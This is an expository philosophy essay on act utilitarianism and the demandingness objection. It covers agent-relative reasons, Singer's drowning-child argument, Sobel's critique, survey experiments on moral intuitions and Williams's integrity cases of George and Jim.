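# Utilitarian morality and the personal point of view: the demandingness objection and agent-relative reasons

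## The impartial standard and the personal point of view

Utilitarianism is a family of moral theories on which the rightness of what people do depends on how well individuals fare. According to the best-known of these, act utilitarianism, an act is right only if no available alternative would produce more total welfare. Everyone's welfare counts equally, so a person who follows the theory may favour her own projects, friends or children only when no alternative would produce more total welfare. Many philosophers think this requires too much sacrifice from the agent, the person who has to act. According to their demandingness objection, a moral theory that requires too much sacrifice from the agent is mistaken.

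### Act utilitarianism and consequentialism

As a rule for ranking options, act utilitarianism works like this. List the options open to the agent. For each one, work out how well every affected individual would fare if the agent took it, with harms as negative numbers, and add the numbers up. The agent must take the option with the highest sum, or any of the top options if several tie. In symbols, where $w_i(a)$ is the welfare of individual $i$ under option $a$,

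$$W(a) = w_1(a) + w_2(a) + \dots + w_n(a),$$

and $a$ is right only if $W(a) \geq W(b)$ for every alternative $b$. The sum $W$ is aggregate welfare. J. J. C. Smart, in his half of Smart and Williams's *Utilitarianism For and Against* (1973), left it open whether the sum runs over all human beings or over all sentient ones. Since nobody knows every effect of an act beforehand, most versions work with expected values, so that each possible result counts in proportion to its probability.

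The rule combines three claims, and a person can accept any two of them without the other. The first is that welfare is all that matters. G. E. Moore rejected this claim but kept the other two, since he thought that beauty, for instance, adds to the goodness of the world. The second is that everyone's welfare counts equally. An ethical egoist, who holds that each person ought to do whatever is best for herself, rejects this claim but still seeks to maximise welfare. The third is that the agent must produce the largest total available, whereas a less demanding theory might require only a large enough one.

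Act utilitarianism is a form of consequentialism. In *The Rejection of Consequentialism*, Scheffler (1982) describes the standard form, act-consequentialism, as a theory that ranks overall states of affairs from best to worst from an impersonal point of view, so that the ranking is the same for everyone. It then requires each agent always to produce the highest-ranked state of affairs they can. Act utilitarianism ranks states of affairs by total welfare. Other consequentialists rank them differently, and some, the rule-consequentialists, assess rules by their results and then assess acts by the rules. The demandingness objection applies to much of the family because it arises from the impartial ranking together with the requirement to maximise. Replacing welfare with some other good does not by itself remove the objection, although Brink has argued that the right theory of welfare weakens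 it considerably.

Utilitarianism has survived a great deal of criticism, though Bernard Williams predicted a time, not far off, when "we hear no more of it". Scheffler quotes this prediction and agrees that utilitarianism probably misidentifies the best outcomes. He attributes its survival to a feature he finds deeply plausible, which is that it always permits a person to do what would lead to the best outcome overall. It is hard at first to see how doing the most good could be wrong, even if one doubts that it is always required.

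### The personal point of view

*The Demands of Consequentialism* (Mulgan, 1994) illustrates the doubt with an everyday choice. Affluent, a well-off citizen of a developed country who already gives a significant amount to charity, sits at her desk with her chequebook and two pamphlets, one from a reputable aid organisation and one from a music teacher who could teach her children. She can afford the lessons or a further donation, but not both. She buys the lessons because she loves her children, knowing that the charity would have done far more good with the money.

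Mulgan gives no figures, but invented ones can illustrate the comparison. Suppose the lessons would add 8 units to the children's welfare and 2 to Affluent's own, while the donation would add 200 units spread over a number of strangers. Measured as gains over doing neither, $W(\text{lessons}) = 10$ and $W(\text{donation}) = 200$, so buying the lessons is wrong under act utilitarianism. The theory counts her family's 10 units the same as anyone else's. The lessons would come out ahead only if she counted each unit of her family's welfare as more than 20 units of a stranger's.

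The personal point of view is the standpoint from which a person's own projects, interests and attachments matter out of proportion to their impartial weight. Taking it up involves no factual mistake. Affluent knows which cheque would help more, and she need not think that her children are more important than other children in any sense that a stranger would have to accept. Nor is she selfish in the ordinary sense, since most of the benefit goes to somebody else. She is moved by the fact that these children are hers. From the impartial standpoint, that fact matters only through its effects on the sum.

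Mulgan's version of the demandingness objection is that consequentialism leaves the agent too little time, money and energy for her own projects. Railton (1984), in *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality*, examines a related problem, which he calls alienation. Somebody who tries to live up to morality's demands may become estranged from her own commitments, her feelings, other people, or even morality itself. Either problem can arise without the other. Affluent could lose the music lessons without becoming estranged from her children, and a parent could become estranged from hers without giving up anything that money buys.

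### Agent-neutral and agent-relative reasons

Philosophers describe the clash between the impartial and personal standpoints by sorting reasons for action into two kinds. An agent-neutral reason can be stated without essential reference to the person who has it, so it is a reason for anyone. For example, the fact that an act would reduce misery in the world is an agent-neutral reason to do it. The statement of an agent-relative reason refers back to the person who has it, as when an act would be in the agent's own interest.

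Thomas Nagel gave the distinction a logical form in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970). Every reason, he proposed, fits the following pattern, where $p$ stands for a person, $A$ for an act or event, and $R$ for some description:

*For all $p$ and $A$: if $R$ is true of $A$, then $p$ has a reason to promote $A$.*

Other reasons may outweigh the reason in question. It is agent-relative if its description $R$ contains a free reference to the agent, $p$, and agent-neutral otherwise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* illustrates the test with a phone call that would cheer up a friend. If $R$ is "$A$ will make someone happy", the reason is agent-neutral. The friendship is incidental, and the caller has just as much reason to call a stranger who would enjoy it equally. If $R$ is "$A$ will make $p$'s friend happy", the reason is agent-relative because the friendship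 with $p$ is part of it.

Pain is the simplest test case. The description "$A$ would relieve someone's pain" contains no $p$, so when Ann has a headache, Ben has a reason to fetch the aspirin, just as Ann does. An egoist would rewrite the description as "$A$ would relieve $p$'s pain", which gives Ben no reason to fetch it. Nagel's form makes clear what the two sides disagree about, but it does not settle which description is correct.

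The reason "$A$ would benefit $p$'s child" is agent-relative because it refers to $p$, the agent. It gives Ann a reason to help Ann's child and Ben a reason to help Ben's. A utilitarian cannot capture the same thought by adding parental care to the list of goods that everyone should promote, as *Deontological ethics* (McNaughton and Rawling, Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2011) explains. If the aim is to have as much parental care as possible, then Ann ought to neglect her own children whenever her neglect would lead other parents to provide more care in total. A parent who thinks she has a special reason to look after her own children does not think she should neglect them for that purpose.

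The same distinction applies to promises. The description "$A$ would keep a promise that $p$ made" is relative, and "$A$ would lead to someone's keeping a promise" is neutral. *Agent Neutrality Is the Exclusive Feature of Consequentialism* (Zong, 2000) discusses a case of John Broome's in which the two kinds of reason conflict. A person can either keep her promise or break it and thereby prevent five other people from breaking theirs. The neutral reason favours breaking it, because five promises would then be kept instead of one, but the relative reason favours keeping it, because only that promise is hers.

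Derek Parfit, who coined the present terms in 1979 (Nagel had written of "subjective" and "objective" reasons), drew the distinction informally by saying that a neutral theory gives all agents a common aim, while a relative theory gives different agents different aims. Two rules in Hammerton (2017), *Agent-Relativity and the Foundations of Moral Theory*, show that looking for pronouns is not a reliable way to apply this test. "Each agent must ensure that children are cared for by their parents" contains a pronoun but is neutral, since "their" refers to the children and everyone has the same aim. "Each agent must not kill innocent people" has no pronoun but is relative, because it gives each agent a special concern with killings that she herself would commit. Egoism shows that a theory can apply to everybody without being neutral, since it is thoroughly agent-relative in setting each person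 a different goal.

Philosophers still disagree about the definition. Nagel's pattern makes every reason a reason to promote something, but T. M. Scanlon, among others, denies that all reasons are like that. The competing definitions agree on most of the standard cases, however, and the three above are enough to show why the distinction matters for utilitarianism, which rests on agent-neutral reasons alone. Kagan (1984) explains in *Does Consequentialism Demand Too Much?* that if my projects generate only neutral reasons, I have no more reason to advance them than anyone else has. If they also generate relative reasons, I have reasons that other people lack, and these may be strong enough to outweigh the case for the greater good. Affluent's defence, in these terms, is that she has a reason to buy the lessons and a passer-by does not.

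### Prerogatives and constraints

Agent-relative reasons could limit the pursuit of the best outcome in two ways. A prerogative, also called an agent-centred option, permits agents to give their own interests extra weight and so do less than the impartial best. A constraint prohibits a kind of act, such as killing, even when the act would have the best outcome. With a prerogative, Affluent may either buy the lessons or send the money to the charity. But if a constraint makes it wrong to kill one innocent person to stop someone else from killing two, the agent must let the worse outcome happen.

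Two complaints about utilitarianism correspond to these limits. Critics who say it demands too much want a prerogative. Those who say it permits too much, because it would allow and even require the killing of one person to save two, want a constraint. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Demands and Permissions/Prerogatives* uses the theory of W. D. Ross, a British philosopher writing in 1930, to show that a theory can answer one complaint and remain open to the other. Ross recognised separate duties not to kill, lie or break promises, but held that whenever none of these is at stake a person must produce as much good as she can. Scheffler explored the reverse combination, a "hybrid" theory that has a prerogative and no constraints. With other things equal, the four possible positions give these answers:

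| Theory | Must you give your life to save two strangers? | May you kill one person to save two? |
|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | Yes | Yes, and you must |
| Ross's theory | Yes | No |
| Scheffler's hybrid theory | Not necessarily | Yes |
| Common-sense morality | No | No |

Philosophers have often conflated the complaint that utilitarianism demands too much with the complaint that it permits too much. David Heyd, in a 1982 book on supererogation (good acts that go beyond duty), argued that just as justice forbids punishing an innocent man for the general happiness, it makes it unacceptable to require anyone to work ceaselessly for the welfare of others. Kagan replied that the parallel supports the wrong conclusion. It may well be unjust for society to force a sacrifice on someone, but she may still have a moral duty to make it voluntarily. Heyd's premise is about what others may do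 to her, so it bears on whether utilitarianism permits too much but leaves open what she must do herself.

A constraint can also be demanding for the person it binds. If the only way to save your own life is to kill an innocent person, a prohibition on killing requires you to die. David Sobel has argued that the two complaints are really one. Whoever says that morality asks too much of the donor counts the death she would suffer by helping and leaves out the deaths of the people she declines to help. On Sobel's view, that already assumes that what an agent actively causes matters more than what she allows, which is the assumption behind many constraints. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on moral demands replies that a duty to die rather than kill is demanding even though it only makes the agent allow her own death, so the complaint about demands must rest on the burden a duty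 places on the person who has it. This seems right, but it does not yet explain why that burden should count for more than the burdens on everyone else.

### Chronology

In 1973, Smart still thought the best sustained exposition of act utilitarianism was Henry Sidgwick's *The Methods of Ethics* (1874). Sidgwick was troubled by the conflict between self-interest and the general good, known as the dualism of practical reason. In *Sidgwick's dualism of practical reason*, Brink (1988) distinguishes two readings of it. On the first, utilitarianism and egoism are rival moral theories. On the second, utilitarianism is the correct theory of morality, while egoism is the correct theory of what it is rational for an individual to do. Brink thinks the second was Sidgwick's considered view.

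The modern debate owes much to Williams's half of his book with Smart, in which he attacked consequentialism for requiring people to treat their deepest projects as no more important than anybody else's. In 1982 Scheffler proposed adding a permission to favour one's own interests to an otherwise consequentialist theory. Two years later Kagan reviewed the work of Heyd, Nagel and Scheffler and found the case for such permissions inadequate. He complained that almost everyone accepted that consequentialism demands too much, but most moral philosophers offered no argument for this claim.

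Brink (1986), in *Utilitarian morality and the personal point of view*, defended utilitarianism against the objection and concluded that whatever remains of it is a worry about whether people always have reason to obey morality. He defended utilitarianism again in the last chapter of his 1989 book, *Moral Realism and the Foundations of Ethics*.

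## How a duty to maximise welfare becomes demanding

Act utilitarianism requires people to maximise welfare but doesn't specify any sacrifice, so how much a person must give up depends on the world she lives in. In the actual world, some people have a hundred times as much money as others, an extra dollar does far more for a poor person than for a rich one, and the rich can easily send their money to the poor. To maximise welfare, a well-off person must therefore give up almost everything she has.

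### The donor with 60,000

Suppose a person's welfare is the natural logarithm of her income. This is a common simplification in economics, and it means that doubling anyone's income, rich or poor, adds about 0.69 units of welfare. A donor has 60,000 dollars a year, and a very large number of other people have 600 each. For somebody with income $y$, one more dollar adds roughly $1/y$ units of welfare, so it adds about 1/60,000 of a unit for the donor and 1/600 for a recipient, which is 100 times as much.

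If the donor gives away a total of $g$, spread so thinly that no recipient's income changes much, aggregate welfare changes by

$$\Delta W(g) = \frac{g}{600} - \ln\frac{60{,}000}{60{,}000 - g}.$$

The first term is what the recipients gain and the second is what the donor loses. Each dollar she gives reduces her welfare more than the last, since she has less left, but total welfare keeps rising as long as 1/600 is greater than $1/(60{,}000 - g)$. That holds until she has only 600 dollars left. Giving 59,400 dollars is therefore the only right option, and it would be wrong for her to keep even 700.

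| Income the donor keeps | Her loss so far | Recipients' gain so far | Good done by her next dollar, relative to its cost to her |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54,000 | 0.11 | 10 | 90 times |
| 30,000 | 0.69 | 50 | 50 times |
| 6,000 | 2.30 | 90 | 10 times |
| 1,200 | 3.91 | 98 | 2 times |
| 600 | 4.61 | 99 | equal |

Giving away her first 30,000 halves her income, which lowers her welfare by 0.69 units and raises other people's by 50. Going from 1,200 to 600 halves her income again, so she loses another 0.69 units, but others gain only 1. Act utilitarianism requires her to give the last 600 just as strictly as the first 30,000, because others still gain more than she loses. According to Tanyi's *Moral Demands and Ethical Theory*, Douglas Portmore finds the theory objectionable because it would require people to give up their own lives, and the lives of those they love most, for a net gain of a single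 unit.

The figure of 600 depends on the assumptions. With only nine recipients, the donor would stop when all ten people had 6,540. If half the money were lost, she would stop at 1,200, and if nine-tenths were, at 6,000. She would have no duty to give at all only if 99 dollars in every 100 were lost. An old reply, made by Sidgwick, is that people know far more about the good of their own family and friends than about the good of distant strangers, and so do the most good close to home. This is partly true, but the donor's ignorance would have to be enormous to cancel a ratio of 100 to 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on moral demands argues that a well-off person cannot really doubt that 1,000 dollars will do more for people facing starvation than for her own family.

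A donor might have better grounds for keeping some of her money if poverty would cost her the job that pays for her gifts. Act utilitarianism would then require her to keep whatever lets her give most over her lifetime. That could include a decent flat and a good suit, but only as long as having them let her donate more than she could without them.

The point at which the donor may stop giving also depends on how poor the recipients are. If they had 30,000 each, she could stop once she was down to 30,000 herself, so some utilitarians blame the sacrifice on inequality in the world rather than on the theory. She would also have to give much less if other rich people gave, which raises a separate complaint about fair shares.

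Lives saved are a more concrete measure of what she can do than income gains. GiveWell, an American organisation that evaluates charities, has in recent years estimated that the programmes it recommends save a life for every few thousand dollars. At a round figure of 5,000 dollars, the donor's 59,400 would save nearly twelve lives a year on average, and a tenth of her income would save one. So whenever she spends 5,000 on a kitchen or a holiday, she could have saved a life with that money instead.

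The duty to maximise welfare covers time as well as money. Spending an evening watching television is wrong if a person could do more good by volunteering at a food bank, and volunteering there is wrong if she could do still more good by delivering medical aid abroad. The duty also applies to small sums. In one of the stories Tanyi uses to introduce the objection, someone wonders whether to spend a pound on chocolate or give it to a charity that could use it to help save a child from a painful illness. The charity obviously has the better claim to that pound, but it has the same claim to the next one, so a person who reasons this way about every spare pound will soon have given them all away.

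### The objection, premise by premise

Bruder and Tanyi (2014), in *Overdemanding Consequentialism?*, set out the demandingness objection as a numbered argument. Applied to the donor, it runs:

1. Act utilitarianism requires the donor to give until she has 600 left.
2. Intuitively, this is an unreasonable thing to require of her.
3. So act utilitarianism makes unreasonable demands.
4. No acceptable moral theory makes unreasonable demands.
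5. So act utilitarianism is unacceptable.

The step from 2 to 3 depends on the intuition being reliable, so a critic of the argument can accept that the demand seems unreasonable and still deny that it is. Tanyi also separates two complaints that the word "unreasonable" covers. He calls a theory wrongfully demanding if it requires sacrifices that morality does not require, and unreasonably demanding, in a narrower sense, if it requires sacrifices that the agent lacks decisive reason to make. The second complaint counts against utilitarianism as an account of morality only if moral rationalism is true, that is, if people always have decisive reason to do what morality requires. Most of the older literature is about the first complaint.

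Sidgwick tried to deny premise 1 with his point about local knowledge, but given the arithmetic, that point seems to fail for anyone as rich as the donor. Other utilitarians accept premise 1 and dispute premise 2.

### Singer's pond

The best-known attack on the second premise comes from Peter Singer's 1972 article "Famine, Affluence, and Morality". Singer imagines that you pass a pond where a child is drowning, and you can pull the child out but will dirty your clothes. Almost everyone agrees that you must. Singer argues that there is no morally important difference between this case and giving to famine relief, where you could save a life with a similar sacrifice. If he is right, giving is as strictly required as rescuing the child, and people who think of it as generous but optional are mistaken.

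Singer prefers the full maximising duty, on which the donor gives until she is as badly off as the people she helps, but he recognises that the pond case does not support it. If the rescue ruins 200 dollars' worth of clothes, it lowers the donor's welfare by about 0.003 units on the logarithmic scale. The last 600 dollars she gives under the full duty lowers it by 0.69, roughly two hundred times as much. To support that duty, the argument would have to begin from a case in which you must lose both your legs to save the child, or die to save two children, and it is far from agreed that you must do either. If the comparison holds, the pond case supports a duty to make substantial contributions, which is still much more than everyday morality requires. The cases also differ because no one else in the pond needs help once the child is out, whereas a donor who saves one person from famine still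 faces others in the same position.

Philosophers who resist the argument have to find a relevant difference between saving the child in the pond and donating to charity. One candidate is distance, since the child is a few metres away and famine victims are far off. Another is that you can see which child you will save, but you will never identify the person your donation saves. A third is that only you can reach the child, whereas thousands of people could send the money. Singer, Peter Unger, Kagan and Theron Pummer deny that these differences matter, whether singly or together. Frances Kamm thinks that distance can matter, and Fiona Woollard has argued that at least one of the differences weakens the duty to give.

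Changing the pond case one feature at a time supports Singer's view when the sacrifice is small, but leaves open whether distance and the presence of other helpers reduce what a donor must give when the sacrifice is serious. If she could save the child from another continent by pressing a button that charged her bank account, the distance would hardly excuse her. Nor would it excuse her if a hundred people stood around the pond and none of them moved. But either feature may weaken her duty without cancelling it, and when she would lose only a set of clothes, even a much weaker duty would be strong enough to require the rescue.

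A case in which rescue and charity conflict is more worrying for Singer. You are on your way to make a donation that will save two lives and cannot wait, when you come across the drowning child. If rescue were just another way of doing good, it would be wrong to stop, because the donation would save more lives. But many people think it would be wrong to walk on. Defenders of a separate duty of rescue conclude that the obligation to save the child is stronger than the general duty of beneficence, and that the pond case therefore does not show that the obligation to give to charity is equally strong.

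A utilitarian can reject the verdict and say that you should keep walking. That is consistent, but it weakens the pond argument, which was appealing because it started from something everybody already believed. If the ordinary judgment about the passer-by with the urgent donation is a mistake, the ordinary judgment about the pond may get its strength from the same mistake. Against this objection, Singer's argument is strongest as a challenge to people who give nothing, since even a weaker duty of beneficence would hardly allow the donor to keep all of her 60,000 when giving away the first few thousand would make so little difference to her.

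### Demanding and true

A utilitarian may also accept the whole demand and deny that it counts against the theory. People fall short of many moral standards without concluding that the standards are false. If almost nobody gives as much as the donor ought to, most people may simply be acting wrongly.

Anyone who gives this reply needs to explain why the demand seems so unreasonable. Utilitarians have suggested that people lack information about how the poor live, fail to imagine it, or have evolved intuitions with no particular connection to moral truth. Catherine Wilson suggested in 1993 that those who argue for a permission to do less may be trying to justify keeping their own privileged position. The suspicion is fair, since most people who write about the objection are far closer to the donor than to the recipients, but their interest in the conclusion is only a reason to check it. Anyone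 who rejects the conclusion on this ground would still have to explain why a recipient who came into 60,000 dollars would be wrong to think that he could keep some of it.

Kagan's version of the reply starts from the point that every plausible moral view includes some duty to promote the good. He concludes that those who want to limit that duty must justify the limit, and he argues that none of the proposed justifications works. The Stanford entry notes that this assumes, perhaps controversially, that a limit needs further justification. The assumption seems to favour Kagan's side. If "suffering is bad, so people have a reason to prevent it" needs no deeper support, it is unclear why "a person may keep some of her own life for herself" does.

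The most awkward case for this reply is someone who gave nearly everything. Sobel's *Understanding the Demandingness Objection* describes the life of Harriet Tubman, who escaped from slavery in Maryland and went back between 13 and 19 times to bring out somewhere between 70 and 300 others. A head injury from her childhood in slavery had left her with seizures and sudden attacks of sleep. She travelled in winter, when fewer people were outdoors, with a reward on her head, and later served the Union army as a spy and a nurse. She died almost penniless in a home for the poor that she had founded. Yet she could have freed a few more people by going to places from which escape was easier instead of places where she had family, so her choices were wrong by the maximising standard.

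Hardly anyone can believe that Tubman gave her own family and comfort too much weight. Utilitarians usually answer by separating wrongness from blame. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Singer argue that praising or blaming someone is a further act with its own consequences, and blaming Tubman would do only harm. This explains why nobody should say that she acted wrongly, but utilitarianism still implies that she did, and the objection was to that implication. Tubman's case is most damaging to the requirement that a person do the very most she can. A slightly weaker requirement could be one that Tubman met and nearly everyone else still fails. Sobel presents the case only to show why the objection is appealing, and he goes on to criticise the objection.

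### Sobel's challenge

His criticism concerns whose losses the objection counts. In the donor's case, the figures that make the theory look demanding all measure her losses. If she keeps the money, the recipients lose what they would have gained, and those losses are much larger.

In *The Impotence of the Demandingness Objection*, Sobel makes the point with two people. Joe has two healthy kidneys and could live a decent though reduced life with one. Sally will die without one of his. Consequentialism requires Joe to give up the kidney, and the objection is that this asks too much of him. But Sally could complain that a morality that lets Joe refuse is too demanding on her, because it leaves her to die. Sobel asks why no one who presses the demandingness objection accepts her complaint.

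Suppose the donation would reduce Joe's welfare by 20 units, and that without it Sally would lose 100.

1. A theory that requires the donation imposes a cost of 20, and a theory that lets Joe refuse leaves someone with a cost of 100.
2. If the size of the cost were all that mattered, the permissive theory would be the more demanding of the two.
3. Supporters of the objection hold that only the theory requiring the donation is too demanding.
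4. They must therefore think that a cost which a theory requires someone to bear matters more than a much larger cost which it merely allows to befall someone.
5. Consequentialists reject that claim, so anyone who relies on it has already broken with consequentialism.

The distinction in step 4 closely resembles the familiar one between causing harm and allowing it, but applies to moral theories instead of people. Sobel does not argue that either distinction is mistaken, but he concludes that the demandingness objection must rely on one of them or on something similar. If requiring people to bear a loss is no worse than permitting them to suffer one, the objection fails. If requiring it is worse, consequentialism is false for that reason, and the objection adds nothing.

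Sobel spends most of his article testing whether some other reading of the objection avoids his criticism. He accepts that "demand" can be used to mean only what a theory requires, so that Sally's death is not a demand on her. But defenders of the objection must then show that demands in this sense matter more than other burdens, since a theory could demand little and still leave people far worse off. Another reading concerns whole lifetimes. Over a lifetime, most well-off people would surely sacrifice more by complying with consequentialism than by complying with its rivals. But if everyone complied, the average person would do at least as well under consequentialism as under any other theory, because consequentialism aims to maximise the total. The lifetime reading therefore supports the objection only if it counts what people give up by complying and leaves out what they suffer when others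 do not help them.

A duty to maximise welfare may be too demanding because it never lets up, and people want some time free from moral demands. Sobel replies that the hungry would still be hungry during that time.

He also considers the idea that costs weigh more heavily when a person has to impose them on herself. This would explain the focus on Joe, who must volunteer for surgery. But it would also mean that a morality could become less demanding if it stopped asking people to donate their kidneys and instead required others to take them by force, which nobody would count as an improvement. Some contractualists, who judge moral principles by whether each person could reasonably accept them, say that morality should keep the largest burden on any one person as small as possible. On that view, Sally still has a stronger complaint than Joe, because death is worse than living with one kidney.

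Liam Murphy is also sceptical of the objection, but he thinks a theory's demands include only the effects of people doing what it requires. Sobel's counterexample is a morality identical to the ordinary one except that anyone may do anything to Joe. It doesn't require anyone to hurt him, but if people use this permission, Joe can surely protest that the morality is too demanding because of what he has to put up with.

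Thomas Hurka's view, in the Stanford entry, is that only a duty's effects on the person who has it matter to whether it is demanding, however those effects come about. He relies on the example of the duty to die rather than kill, which is demanding even though it only requires a person to allow her own death. Some philosophers think this duty is occasionally too demanding.

This succeeds against part of Sobel's argument. "Demanding" can mean "burdensome for the person who has the duty", and that definition doesn't mention causing or allowing. But under that definition, the kidney case provides Sobel with a new example. Sally would die if she obeyed the prohibition on taking Joe's kidney by force, so the prohibition places a burden of 100 on her. The duty to donate would place a burden of only 20 on Joe. Almost everyone accepts the prohibition, including those who think the duty to donate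 is excessive, so the size of the burden on the person with the duty cannot explain why one requirement is excessive and the other acceptable. The obvious explanation is that taking a kidney harms someone, while keeping one merely fails to help. Sobel makes this argument in his later article against Woollard, who suggests that the burdens of compliance matter specially because it should be reasonable to expect people to choose to comply with morality.

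A more basic problem is that Hurka's definition identifies which costs count as demands on Joe without giving a consequentialist any reason to give those costs special weight against Sally's. The natural answer is that Joe has a reason, or at least a permission, to protect his own body that other people do not share. Standard consequentialism has no place for this agent-relative consideration, so the objection does depend on something consequentialism denies. Hurka shows that it need not depend on the distinction between causing and allowing, but Sobel is right that it must rest on something other than the size of the sacrifice.

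In the later article, Sobel distinguishes an ambitious version of the objection, on which excessive demands are themselves the fundamental flaw in consequentialism, from an unambitious one, on which the feeling that a demand is excessive is a sign of some flaw or other. His argument against the ambitious version is hard to answer, but it does not refute the unambitious one. If people are confident that Joe may keep his kidney, their confidence is some evidence against a theory that says otherwise, even before anyone can explain the permission. Consequentialists say that the objection begs the question by assuming a difference between what a theory requires and what it permits. In *Intuitions and the Demands of Consequentialism*, Tedesco (2011) argues that this response may itself beg a question about how far such intuitions deserve belief.

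### What people say about the demands

If the objection rests on an intuition, it matters whether people have that intuition. Bruder and Tanyi tested this in two experiments. In the first, 143 students and staff at a German university each read one of four stories. In one story, a newly qualified engineer can either build an orphanage in Africa, which nobody else will build, or take a job at a friend's firm. The researchers varied what she would give up, from simply a job to a very lucrative job that she had always dreamed of. The other stories concerned a detective who must sell his car to pay an informant, an inheritance that could go to fighting disease or towards a house, and a choice between preventing a dangerous fire and attending a hearing vital to one's career.

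For each version, participants said what they would do, what "overall" was the thing to do, and what morality demanded. As the personal sacrifice grew, fewer people chose the option that did the most good. But even when the sacrifice was greatest, on average fewer than half said that the self-interested option was overall the thing to do. The inheritance story had the highest figure, at 63 per cent. When Bruder and Tanyi counted only those who also said that morality did not demand the sacrifice, the share fell below 28 per cent.

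Their second experiment used real money. They asked 357 people to divide 100 euros between themselves and a UNICEF vaccination programme, knowing that one randomly chosen person's decision would be carried out. To make the money harder to part with, the researchers had some participants think of ways to spend it, and led some to believe that they had earned it by estimating how many dots they saw. Participants who received both treatments said on average that they had reason to keep just under 60 euros, and that they would keep 67.50. When they considered only morality, they said on average that it allowed them to keep about 26.

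In a later, larger survey, reported in *Consequentialism and Its Demands*, Tanyi and Bruder (2014) questioned 1,001 German adults, chosen to match the population in gender, age and education. They used eight stories and dropped two that produced hardly any disagreement with the consequentialist option. In the most demanding versions of the remaining six, fewer than 55 per cent of people thought they had more reason to take the self-interested course. On the stricter count, fewer than 29 per cent did. People with less schooling were slightly more likely to side with self-interest, but the share did not exceed 57 per cent in any educational group. Tanyi and Bruder compare these figures with other studies of moral intuitions, which have sometimes found agreement of around 90 per cent, and conclude that there is reason to doubt that the intuition behind the objection is widespread.

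The surveys show that people take the size of a sacrifice into account and often think that morality can require a serious one. They are weaker evidence about premise 2. In the harshest version of one story, a participant who gives a freezing man a favourite jacket worth 180 euros takes on a tiny part of what act utilitarianism requires. On the income scale above, that is a loss of about 0.003 units, against 4.61 for the donor who gives everything the theory requires. Some stories involve larger losses, such as a career or a home, but none describes a life of giving down to the level of the poorest, which is the demand that philosophers call excessive.

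The wording of the questions is a further problem. A participant who says that building the orphanage is "the thing to do" may think it admirable but not required, and she had no way to answer that either choice was permissible. If she also says that morality does not demand it, she agrees with Heyd and other defenders of supererogation that some good acts go beyond duty, and she disagrees with act utilitarianism about what is right. The stricter count leaves her out because it includes only people who found the self-interested option better supported overall. The researchers counted this way because they read the objection as a claim about decisive reasons. On the older reading, which concerns what morality requires, she counts as an objector.

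The UNICEF result can support either side. Bruder and Tanyi, who took the consequentialist option to be giving the money away, stress that people on average thought morality required them to give nearly three-quarters of it. But this means people also thought they could permissibly keep 26 euros, which is still partiality, even if slight. The average also doesn't show how many people thought they should give everything and how many thought they need give nothing.

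Even a perfect survey could not show whether the majority is correct. Bruder and Tanyi reason that the more people share an intuition, the more likely it is to be right. This is sensible if people form their judgments independently and without a common bias, but utilitarians who trace the intuition to self-interest deny that this condition holds. A survey can still show that a philosopher was wrong to write "everyone would agree", which is useful because the literature on demandingness is full of such sentences.

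In *The Costs of Being Consequentialist* (2018), Jim Everett and colleagues asked participants to compare characters who helped a member of their own family with characters who used the same time or money to do more good for strangers. Participants tended to prefer the first kind as a friend or spouse, though this preference did not carry over in the same way to the choice of a political leader. A utilitarian can explain this finding without giving up any part of the theory, since people have an obvious interest in having friends who will put them first. Someone might even believe that the donor is right to give away 59,400 dollars and still not want to be married to her.

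## Williams's argument from integrity

The donor objects to the size of her sacrifice, and Sobel replies that other people would lose more if she kept her money. Bernard Williams's objection to utilitarianism is harder to answer this way. In his half of Smart and Williams, he argues that the theory misdescribes how people are related to their own actions. One of his two main examples is a man who would gain financially by doing what utilitarianism requires.

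### George and Jim

George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and cannot find work. Poor health limits the jobs he could do, so his wife supports the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George says he cannot accept because he opposes such weapons. The older chemist replies that the laboratory will carry on without George, and that the job will otherwise go to a man with no scruples, who would probably advance the research faster. George's wife sees nothing particularly wrong with the research.

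Jim is on a botanical expedition when he wanders into a small South American town. Soldiers have lined up twenty villagers, picked at random, and are about to shoot them as a warning to protesters. The captain offers Jim, as an honoured foreign guest, the privilege of killing one of them himself. If he accepts, the other nineteen will go free. If he declines, a soldier called Pedro will kill all twenty. Jim has no chance of overpowering the soldiers, and the villagers are begging him to accept.

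Act utilitarianism requires George to take the job and Jim to shoot. To illustrate George's case, suppose the job would bring his family 30 units of welfare, his slower work would prevent 50 units of expected harm, and his distress would lower his own welfare by 40. Taking the job is then 40 units better than refusing it.

Jim might doubt whether the captain will keep his word. If the probability that he will is $p$, the expected number of deaths if Jim shoots is

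$$1 + 19(1-p) = 20 - 19p,$$

against 20 if he refuses, so shooting has the better expected outcome whenever $p$ is above zero. Williams made the same point in a later essay, *Utilitarianism and moral self-indulgence*, where he called it a cop-out to escape every such dilemma by doubting the people who make the threats.

Williams thinks that the utilitarian answer is wrong in George's case and probably right in Jim's. In both cases he objects to treating the answer as obvious and to the considerations utilitarians use to reach it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* (2006) therefore calls it a mistake to read the two stories as counterexamples, meant to refute utilitarianism by showing that it gives wrong answers. That is right about Jim's case, but George's does seem to be a counterexample, though it may also serve another purpose.

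A utilitarian could try to agree with Williams about George by giving more weight to his distress. If the job would make him miserable enough to lose 100 units, he ought to refuse it. Williams argues that a consistent utilitarian cannot rely on this reply. George would be distressed because he thinks the work is wrong, and by utilitarian standards he is mistaken.

Williams compares George's case with that of a society in which a prejudiced majority cannot bear the sight of a harmless minority. If the majority's distress counts, removing the minority could be right when the majority is large and prejudiced enough. A utilitarian can avoid this result by ignoring distress that rests on beliefs that are irrational by utilitarian standards, but must then ignore George's distress too. Williams concedes that classical utilitarians would count both. Even so, they would let George refuse because the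 job would upset him, whereas he refuses because he thinks taking it would be wrong.

### Negative responsibility

Williams traces the utilitarian answers to a doctrine he calls negative responsibility, which holds that people are just as responsible for what they allow or fail to prevent as for what they do. He thinks consequentialists are committed to it because they attach ultimate value only to states of affairs. If Jim refuses to shoot, knowing that this will lead to a worse state of affairs, he is responsible for that result even though someone else will do the killing. Williams sees this as an extreme form of impartiality. Many moral views hold that it makes no difference in itself who receives a benefit or suffers a harm, and consequentialists add that it makes no difference who produces the benefit or harm.

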